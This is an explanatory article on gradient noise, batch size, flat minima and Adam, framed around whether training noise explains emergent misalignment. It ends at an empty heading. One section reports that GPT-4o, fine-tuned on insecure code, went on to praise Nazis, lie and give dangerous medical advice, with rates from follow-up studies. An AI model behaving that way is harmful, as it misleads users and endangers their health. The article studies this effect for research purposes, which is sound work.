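# Gradient noise, flat minima, and how broadly models learn from narrow data

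## Background: minibatches, loss surfaces and fine-tuning on narrow data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way of training neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. SGD improves the outputs by changing the weights in many small steps. Each step uses only a few random training examples, which makes it noisy. According to a long-standing hypothesis, this noise steers networks towards "flat" solutions, which work better on new data. The same noise might help explain why a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes becomes harmful on unrelated subjects.

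### Losses, gradients and batches

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the training examples. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. If the slope for a weight is positive, raising that weight a little raises the loss, so training lowers it. In the form that Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give (with the letters changed), one step of SGD is

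$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla f_i(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, and $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples averaged in one update, typically 32 to 512, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the length of the step. Full-batch training uses every example at every step.

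Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. It appears even in a model with a single weight $w$ and two training examples, where the loss is $(w-2)^2$ on one example and $(w-4)^2$ on the other. The average loss has its minimum at $w = 3$, where no small change to the weight lowers it. At $w = 0$, the two gradients are −4 and −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, a full-batch step, which uses their average, moves the weight to 0.6, while a batch of one moves it to 0.4 or 0.8. At $w = 3$, the gradients are 2 and −2. Their average is zero, so full-batch training stops, but a batch of one still moves the weight, to 2.8 or 3.2.

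### Why many settings fit the same data

The one-weight model has a single best setting, but large networks have many. For example, suppose a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, multiplies its input by $ab$, and the right multiplier for its only training example is 1. The loss $(ab-1)^2$ is zero along the whole curve $ab = 1$. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proved a general version. If a network with $n$ weights is trained on $d$ data points, $n$ is larger than $d$, and the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, then the settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$ (possibly after a tiny change to the data).

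Counting dimensions does not show that these fits behave differently, since every point on the curve $ab = 1$ computes the same function. Experiments give better evidence that perfect fits can differ. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 86 to 89% on new ones. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again reached 100% on the training pictures but 9.8% on new ones, no better than guessing.

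This result shows that the network can memorise, but not that SGD could reach a bad solution to the original problem, because random labels create a different problem. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) showed this by constructing starting weights from the unlabelled training pictures alone. From those weights, SGD on the true labels converged to minima that generalise badly.

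The training data therefore only partly determine which solution training finds. The rest depends on what are usually called inductive biases. Quintin, who compiled roundups of alignment research on the forum LessWrong, defines these as the factors that incline a training process towards some types of model over others. They include the starting weights and the network's architecture, and may include gradient noise.

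### Flat and sharp minima

Gradient noise is proposed to influence which minimum training reaches, depending on the shape of the loss around each one. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this shape. With one weight, it is a single number, the curvature. For example, a loss curve might have two minima of equal depth, with a loss of $50(w+1)^2$ near $w = -1$, where the curvature is 100, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ near $w = 2$, where the curvature is 1. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the first minimum, which is called sharp, and by 0.005 at the second, which is called flat.

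With many weights, the curvature depends on direction. Cooper also showed that, under mild conditions, the Hessian at a perfect fit has $d$ positive eigenvalues (curvatures along independent directions) and $n - d$ that are zero, so even a sharp minimum is level in most directions. Keskar and colleagues similarly found in practice that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply only within a small share of the directions, for instance 5%. Researchers have to make further choices to turn these curvatures into one number for "sharpness", and those choices matter a good deal when they test whether flatness predicts anything.

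In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) gave a reason from information theory to prefer flat minima. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays small and the network computes almost the same function. The exact weights matter little inside such a region, so they can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits.

Their coding scheme starts with an interval that contains the weight, cuts it in half, records a 0 or a 1 for the half that holds the weight, and repeats until the remaining interval lies within the tolerated error. Suppose both minima above lie between −8 and 8, and the loss is allowed to rise by 0.005. (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set the tolerance on changes in the network's outputs; this example uses the loss instead.) The flat minimum allows an error of 0.1 either way, which takes 8 bits, while the sharp one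 allows only 0.01, which takes 11. For a whole network, the number of bits is, up to a constant, the sum of $-\log \Delta w$ over all the weights, where $\Delta w$ is the tolerated error in each. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then appealed to the principle of minimum description length, according to which models that take fewer bits to describe should generalise better.

They also built an algorithm that searches for flat minima directly, by adding the bit cost to the training error. They tested it on a small classification task with 200 noisy training points, where no method could get below 9.27% errors. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while the flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it. The result favours flat minima, but the networks were tiny and the algorithm was designed to seek flatness, so the experiment doesn't test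 whether SGD's noise finds flat minima.

The argument that a model described in few bits will generalise well is weaker than it looks. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems of learning theory link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of a single model. Description length also depends on the encoding, so a description that is short in one encoding can be long in another. These objections apply to the bits argument because it ranks individual weight settings by description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own derivation depends on a chosen prior over functions, under which they "postulate that the most probable network" is a flat one.

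A more visual argument starts from the assumption that the loss on new data has its minimum near, but not at, the training minimum. A shift of 0.1 then raises the loss a hundred times more at the sharp minimum than at the flat one. A commenter on Quintin's roundup objected that this only restates the question, because it depends on the training and new-data minima being close together. The case for flat minima therefore has to rest mostly on experiments.

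### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a huge body of text, which takes most of the computation. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset to give it a skill or a manner. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of gradient steps as pretraining but starts from the pretrained weights.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a model with billions of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less of both. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition $BA$, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in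 the language model GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 786,432. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, so gradient noise can push the model only in directions that changes to $A$ and $B$ can produce.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 user requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users did not ask for vulnerable code, and the answers did not warn of it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in contexts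 unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, reports that the fine-tuned model gave insecure answers to over 80% of coding requests (the in-domain rate). It misbehaved on a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time (the out-of-domain rate), against 0% for the original GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that this set had only eight questions, which the original team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide, because picking questions after seeing the answers favours those on which the model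 happened to misbehave.

Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same kind of coding requests with secure answers. The other, the educational version, kept the insecure answers word for word and changed only the users' messages, to give a legitimate reason for wanting such code, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that neither dataset produced broad misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough; what the request implied about the answer also mattered. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test questions carried cues from the training prompts.

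Wang and colleagues reproduced the main effect in GPT-4o and also obtained it from bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. It is much less dependable in other models. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code with LoRA at rank 32, only two became misaligned under both random seeds they tried.

Much like the image data, the 6,000 insecure-code examples leave open which solution the model learns. They don't determine how it should answer a bored user who wants something to do. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged would fit the examples about as well as one that has become harmful in general. Schreiber and Goldstein's saved checkpoints suggest that training can reach such narrow solutions. After 8 of 40 steps, one of the two susceptible models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had acquired at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill but was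 not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code.

Test generalisation means performing well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Here, that would mean giving vulnerable answers to new coding requests. Breadth is how far the behaviour extends to domains absent from the fine-tuning data, such as medical questions after training on code.

### The argument from noise to breadth

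If gradient noise helps decide which solution training finds, it might also help decide between a narrow solution and a broad one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Batch size and learning rate set the strength of the gradient noise: smaller batches and higher learning rates make training noisier.
2. Noise selects flat minima over sharp ones.
3. Flat minima generalise better.
4. Among the solutions that fit a narrow dataset, broad ones are flatter than narrow ones.

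Conclusion: noisier fine-tuning gives broader behaviour.

The first three premises state the older hypothesis, roughly as Keskar and colleagues stated it for image and speech classifiers. The fourth extends it to emergent misalignment. The conclusion needs only premises 1, 2 and 4, because premise 3 is about test generalisation and the conclusion is about breadth, but premise 3 makes the argument more plausible. If flat minima generalise because they are simple, then a general habit of giving harmful answers might be flatter than the same habit restricted to code, since the restriction takes extra bits to state. This reasoning is subject to the problem with description length that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise.

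The training runs also differ in length. Keskar and colleagues trained their networks until the loss stopped improving, which gave the noise a long time to have an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs on insecure code lasted 43 updates at a batch size of 128. Dubiński and colleagues used a batch size of 4, so one pass over 6,000 examples takes 1,500 updates. Premise 2 is about where training settles, and a run of a few dozen updates may end before it settles.

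## Gradient noise: its size, its shape and the role of batch size

According to Premise 1, the strength of gradient noise depends on the batch size and the learning rate. For plain SGD, this follows from elementary statistics. Most developers of language models use the Adam optimiser, for which the dependence is weaker.

### How averaging shrinks the noise

Every training example has its own gradient, and the per-example gradient covariance measures how much these gradients differ. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define it (with some letters changed) as

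$$\Sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla f_i(w)\,\nabla f_i(w)^\top\right] - G(w)\,G(w)^\top$$

Here $G$ is the gradient over the whole training set and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over examples. If the model has only one weight, $\Sigma$ is an ordinary variance, and if it has more, $\Sigma$ is a matrix whose diagonal holds the gradient's variance for each weight.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $B$ independently drawn gradients has covariance $B\Sigma$. The batch average is this sum divided by $B$, so its covariance is $B\Sigma/B^2 = \Sigma/B$. The standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

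As an example, take a model that multiplies its input $x$ by a single weight $w$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ on a training point $(x, y)$. The gradient on that point is $(wx-y)x$. Four points give these gradients at $w = 0$:

| $x$ | $y$ | Gradient at $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | −8 |
| −2 | −4 | −8 |

The full gradient is −5. A batch of one gives −2 or −8, each off by 3, so the variance is 9. A batch of two, drawn with replacement, gives −2 a quarter of the time, −8 a quarter of the time and −5 half the time, so the variance is 4.5, half that of a batch of one.

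Training programs usually shuffle the data and go through it without repeats. In the four-point example, this leaves six possible pairs. One gives −2, one gives −8 and four give −5, so the variance drops to 3. McCandlish and colleagues note that without replacement the variance scales like $1/B - 1/N$ for a training set of $N$ examples, which reaches zero when the batch is the whole set. The correction is small in fine-tuning. With 6,000 examples and a batch of 128, it lowers the variance by about 2%.

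Shuffling matters more over a whole pass through the data, because each example appears exactly once. If the weights barely moved, the errors of the batches would cancel by the end of the pass. In one-pass fine-tuning, the noise therefore has a lasting effect only to the extent that the gradients change during training.

### Why the learning rate matters

Each step multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate $\eta$, so the noise it adds to the weights has covariance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. Suppose training takes $k$ steps with independent batches, and $G$ and $\Sigma$ hardly change meanwhile. The weights move by $-\eta k G$ on average, and the accumulated noise has covariance $k\eta^2\Sigma/B$. To compare two settings fairly, hold the average movement fixed by fixing $\tau = \eta k$. Then

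$$k\,\eta^2\,\frac{\Sigma}{B} = \tau\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

For the same progress, the accumulated noise depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size $B$ only through the noise-to-step ratio, $\eta/B$. In the four-point example, 20 steps from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of one move the weight by about 0.1, with a variance of 0.00018. Ten steps with both the learning rate and the batch size doubled give the same movement and variance. Doubling only the batch size halves the variance.

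*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derived a closely related quantity, $\eta(N/B - 1)$, which is roughly $\eta N/B$ when the batch is small. For a given training set, that is the noise-to-step ratio times a constant.

The linear scaling rule keeps the ratio of learning rate to batch size fixed by multiplying both by the same number. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) tested the rule by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, which cut training from 29 hours on 8 graphics processors to one hour on 256. The rule broke down early in training, when the weights change quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. The rule also failed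 for batches much larger than 8,000 images, where accuracy fell rapidly.

This success does not show that noise matters, because the rule would work even if noise had no effect on the result. Goyal and colleagues derived the rule without mentioning noise, by comparing several small steps with one large step. If the gradient stays nearly constant, the large step covers the same distance only if its learning rate is larger in proportion to the number of small steps it replaces.

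At a fixed learning rate, reducing the batch size from 128 to 4 multiplies the noise-to-step ratio by 32, but it also multiplies the number of steps in each pass through the data by 32, so the weights can move much further. If the smaller batch gives a different model, either change could be the reason.

### The shape of the noise

In a network with many weights, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Along a direction $v$ of unit length, its variance is $v^\top\Sigma v/B$. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, explain why the strong directions tend to be the sharp ones. With a squared-error loss, the gradient on an example is the error in the output times the gradient of the output itself. If a small move in some direction changes the outputs a lot, the per-example gradients along it are large. The loss also curves steeply there, for the same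 reason. This suggests the approximation

$$\Sigma(w) \approx 2\,L(w)\,F(w)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $F$ (the Fisher matrix) averages the products of the output gradients. At a perfect fit, $F$ equals the Hessian.

The approximation assumes that the full gradient is small compared with the per-example gradients, and that the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient. Wu and colleagues accept that the approximation cannot hold in general, so they measured how closely $\Sigma$ and $F$ align. In four kinds of model, including fully connected and convolutional networks, the similarity stayed close to 1 throughout training, where 1 means the two matrices have the same shape. They also proved a weaker form of alignment for linear networks and for models with fixed random features.

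Because of the factor $L(w)$, the noise depends on the weights and shrinks as the fit improves. In the four-point example, the gradients are $(w-2)x^2$, so their variance is 9 at $w = 0$, 2.25 at $w = 1$ and zero at $w = 2$, where the model fits every point. At $w = 2$, every batch has a gradient of zero, so training stops whatever the batch size.

Noisy labels change this. Suppose the first two labels are wrong by one, at 3 and −1 instead of 2 and −2. The best weight is still 2, but the gradients there are −1, 1, 0 and 0. The full gradient is zero, but the variance is 0.5, so small batches keep moving the weight. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves a more general version for a model with fixed features. The variance of the gradient noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, up to constants, and once label noise dominates, the gradient noise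 no longer shrinks as the remaining error falls.

Language models are closer to the noisy case. Many replies could follow the same request, so the per-example gradients keep differing until the model has memorised the particular replies in its data. Some noise remains even then, because language models train with a cross-entropy loss. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the gradient of this loss reaches zero on every example only if the weights grow without limit.

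Zhang, Yang and Tu also found that noise variance can grow faster than curvature, rather than in proportion to it. They compared the two along the sharpest 1,000 directions within single layers of image classifiers. The variance rose as a power of the curvature, with an exponent of about 1 for squared error but up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. Their explanation is that the Hessian averages the curvatures of individual examples, while the noise covariance averages the squares of those curvatures, which gives more weight to the largest ones.

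Studies of other kinds of model found the same direction of effect. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) found stronger gradient noise in sharper directions in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian for small networks, including a version of the language model NanoGPT, and found that the gradient noise mostly lined up with the Hessian's main directions. Networks small enough for that calculation provide only weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

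Alignment supports premise 2 in that noise concentrated in sharp directions disturbs a network more in a sharp minimum than in a flat one. But it also limits premise 2, because the loss is level along Cooper's surface of perfect fits, and aligned noise hardly pushes in level directions. If the noise moves a network from one perfect fit to a flatter one nearby, it has to do so indirectly, by shaking the network in the sharp directions.

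### The critical batch size

Larger batches cost more computation, so developers want to know when they stop being worth it. McCandlish and colleagues approached this in 2018 by asking how much a single step can lower the loss. If the loss is roughly quadratic, its expected value after a step is

$$L - \eta\,|G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The middle term is the gain from going downhill. The last is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best learning rate, the expected improvement is

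$$\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

The gradient noise scale, $B_{\text{noise}}$, compares the noise with the gradient and is different from the noise-to-step ratio. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, but adds almost no progress when the batch is much larger. In the four-point example with two wrong labels, $B_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.38 at $w = 0$ but 8.4 at $w = 1.9$, because the gradient shrinks near the minimum while the noise persists.

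The critical batch size is the corresponding quantity for a whole training run. McCandlish and colleagues defined it as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, where $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of examples, and $S_{\min}$ the smallest number of steps, needed to reach a given performance. By their formula, a run at that batch size needs twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of steps. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for a system that played Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. McCandlish and colleagues studied how efficiently training lowers the loss and explicitly left generalisation aside, so two batch sizes below the critical one might still lead to different minima.

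In practice, McCandlish and colleagues usually estimated the critical batch size with a simpler noise scale, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, by assuming equal curvature in every direction. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it without that assumption. They continued training from saved checkpoints of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B (with about 1 and 7 billion weights), using several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the loss. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (word pieces). The simple noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1B model with a batch that started at 1,024 documents and doubled twice. It reached a slightly lower loss than a run that stayed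 at 1,024, in 43% fewer steps.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) instead defined the critical size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. Across models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, it grew with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed that the critical size also depends on the optimiser. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the newer optimiser Muon kept improving as the batch grew, while a common version of Adam did not. The tests used models with 30 and 72 billion weights and included final batches of 50 and 75 million tokens.

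*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) goes further and argues that the 2018 theory no longer describes current pretraining. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) takes a milder view, treating the noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns diminish but not an exact estimate. Merrill and colleagues' measurements support at least the milder view.

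In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples, choosing the best learning rate for each batch size. Batch size alone could change test accuracy by more than 10%. The best batch size depended on the number of examples, but hardly on the LoRA rank or model size. Most of their runs made a single pass over the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. Batch size still had an effect in runs with equal numbers of updates, though these runs did not rule out a contribution from the number of updates.

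Lee and Lee also give a theoretical reason, which is that the noise scale in a simple linear model nearly equals the number of training examples. But the labels in that model are random and unrelated to the inputs, so its full gradient comes only from chance patterns in the sample. The result may not carry over to data with a real pattern.

### What Adam changes

Adam adjusts the step separately for each weight. It keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient:

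$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the batch gradient, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older values decay in the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

When a weight's noise is much larger than its gradient $G$, $\sqrt{v}$ settles near $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the per-example variance. If we ignore the averaging in $m$, each step then moves the weight by $-\eta G\sqrt{B}/\sigma$ on average, plus a random part with a standard deviation of about $\eta$. A larger batch increases the average movement but doesn't shrink the random part, because Adam scales it back up. Adding up the steps as before, the noise for a given amount of progress is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$ instead of $\eta/B$.

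Premise 1 therefore holds under Adam in a weaker form. Going from a batch of 128 to a batch of 4 at the same learning rate makes the accumulated variance about 6 times larger, not 32 times. The corresponding scaling rule is to double the learning rate when the batch grows fourfold. Adam also changes the shape of the noise. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, which evens out the noise across weights. The noise in Adam's updates therefore need not follow the Hessian as closely as the noise in SGD's updates does.

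Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, used a similar analysis to explain why Adam usually beats SGD on language models. They studied a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Its average movement per step grows with the square root of the batch size, up to a limit, whereas SGD's does not depend on the batch size. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps, and early in training SGD does not move further per step to compensate.

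Their experiments fit this account. They trained a 160-million-weight model at batch sizes from 8 to 1,024. SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients, matched Adam at small batch sizes and fell behind as the batch size grew. It also beat Adam in longer runs with a 410-million-weight model at batch size 8 and a 1-billion-weight model at batch size 16. Srećković and colleagues put SGD's critical batch size close to 1.

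Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested a wider range of batch sizes, from 1 to 4,096. In a model with 30 million weights, all four optimisers they tuned did best at a batch size of one, where the differences between them were small. They then trained a 1.3-billion-weight model using SGD without momentum at a batch size of one, and it matched a standard Adam run at a batch size of 512. That comparison somewhat favours SGD, because they tried four learning rates for it but used published default settings for the Adam run. When they tuned the learning rate for every optimiser on a 124-million-weight model, SGD did slightly worse.

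Earlier experiments had found that Adam does badly with small batches. Marek and colleagues traced this to $\beta_2$, which developers usually leave unchanged. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a gradient's contribution to $v$ halves every 13 or 14 steps. Those steps cover about 7,000 sequences at a batch of 512 but only 13 or 14 at a batch of one, so $v$ becomes a very noisy estimate. They proposed keeping the half-life fixed in tokens, which means replacing $\beta_2$ with $\beta_2^{B'/B}$ when the batch changes from $B$ to $B'$. Going from a batch of 512 to a batch of one, 0.95 becomes 0.9999. When they repeated an earlier experiment with this correction, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as 128 and 256.

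The square-root rule for the learning rate did less well. Under this rule, the learning rate should increase 32-fold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, but in the 30-million-weight model an increase of about 3-fold worked better. Marek and colleagues suspect that language-model training stops far from convergence, where the gradient is still large relative to the noise. If so, a calculation that assumes noise dominates will predict the best learning rate poorly, and the noise has less influence on where training ends up.

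The correction to $\beta_2$ applies to fine-tuning too. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems, and raised $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.997 when they cut the batch size from 16 to 1. Comparing batch sizes of 4 and 128 without such a correction changes the amount of data averaged into $v$ by a factor of 32, so the comparison cannot show that gradient noise alone caused a difference in the model's behaviour.

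## The large-batch generalisation gap

Larger batches make training less noisy, but they often produce a network that does worse on new data, even when it fits the training data equally well. Researchers call this the generalisation gap. It first led many of them to believe premises 2 and 3, that noise steers training towards flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. If both are true, reducing the noise should lower test accuracy. The gap also has more mundane explanations, because changing the batch size changes more than the noise.

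### The original experiment

In 2016 Keskar and colleagues trained six classifiers with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of 10% of the training set. They used the Adam optimiser for both, ran each setup from five random starting points, and trained until the loss stopped improving. The average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights $w$. Inside the box, each weight $w_i$ may change by at most $0.001\,(|w_i|+1)$. The sharpness is then

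$$100 \times \frac{\max_{w' \in \text{box}} L(w') - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

| Network | Data | Large batch | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6,000 | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | about 72,000 | 64.02% / 59.45% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80.04% / 77.26% | 29 / 707 |
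| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5,000 | 49.58% / 46.45% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 63.08% / 57.81% | 13 / 422 |

The large batch did worse on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and its minima were 9 to 220 times sharper. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then fall during training.

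Keskar and colleagues concluded that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they reach a flat one, where the noise is too weak to push them out. To test this, they trained with a batch of 256 for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued training from each save with a large batch. The early saves led to sharp minima and poor accuracy, while later ones led to flatter minima and good accuracy. This fits their account, but the later saves had also received many more updates.

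Another of their results is evidence that sharpness doesn't explain the whole gap. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the accuracy gap nearly closed but the large-batch minima stayed sharp. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with the large batch and 89.82% with the small one. The large-batch sharpness was still 469, compared with 8.7 for the small batch in the original runs. A network can therefore be very sharp by this measure and still generalise as well as a flat one.

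### Equal passes, unequal updates

For the same number of passes through the data, a large-batch run makes far fewer updates than a small-batch run. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 196 updates with a batch size of 256, but only 10 with a batch size of 5,000.

A model with no gradient noise at all shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 identical training examples each have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. Every batch then gives the same gradient, and each step with a learning rate of 0.01 closes 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum at $w = 1$. Starting from $w = 0$:

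| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | Updates | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 3 | 300 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 30 | 300 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 0.96 |

After three passes the small-batch run is far ahead, but noise is not the cause. The large-batch run can catch up with more updates or a higher learning rate. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of updates favours the large batch instead, because it has then processed ten times as many examples.

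Keskar and colleagues' main runs avoid the simplest form of this problem because they continued until the loss stopped improving. The runs behind their plots of accuracy against batch size don't avoid it, because they all lasted 100 passes through the training data. In those runs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply once the batch exceeded about 500.

### Too few updates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that the gap comes from large-batch runs making fewer updates. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size they tried. A random walk behaves the same way on a rugged surface where the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. By their informal argument, reaching a minimum of width $d$ takes about $e^d$ updates, so a large-batch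 run may end before it reaches a wide one. They therefore accept that flat minima generalise better, and dispute only why large batches miss them.

Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but that is poor evidence that more updates would not have helped. Hoffer and colleagues found that training longer at a high learning rate kept improving the final model even while the validation error (the error on held-out examples) stayed level. The improvement appeared only after they lowered the learning rate.

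"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network), then added fixes to large-batch training one at a time. On CIFAR-10, a 44-layer residual network reached 92.83% accuracy with the small batch and 86.10% with the large one after the same number of passes through the data. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size brought large-batch accuracy up to 89.30%.

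The next repair was to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the batch. Changing the batch size therefore changes the function the network computes during training. Computing these statistics over groups of 128 examples raised accuracy to 90.50%. Finally, giving the large batch as many updates as the small one, which took 32 times as many passes through the data, raised accuracy to 93.07%. The full set of repairs matched or beat the small batch on five of the six networks in the main comparison and came within 0.13 points on the other.

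This shows that large batches can generalise well, but not that noise is irrelevant. Multiplying $B$ by 32 and $\eta$ by $\sqrt{32}$ leaves the noise covariance of each update, $\eta^2\Sigma/B$, unchanged, so with equal numbers of updates the repaired runs had about as much total noise as the small-batch runs. Hoffer and colleagues also tried keeping the original learning rate and restoring the noise by multiplying each example's gradient by a random number. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate, which suggests that noise partly explains the improvement.

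### Badly tuned learning rates

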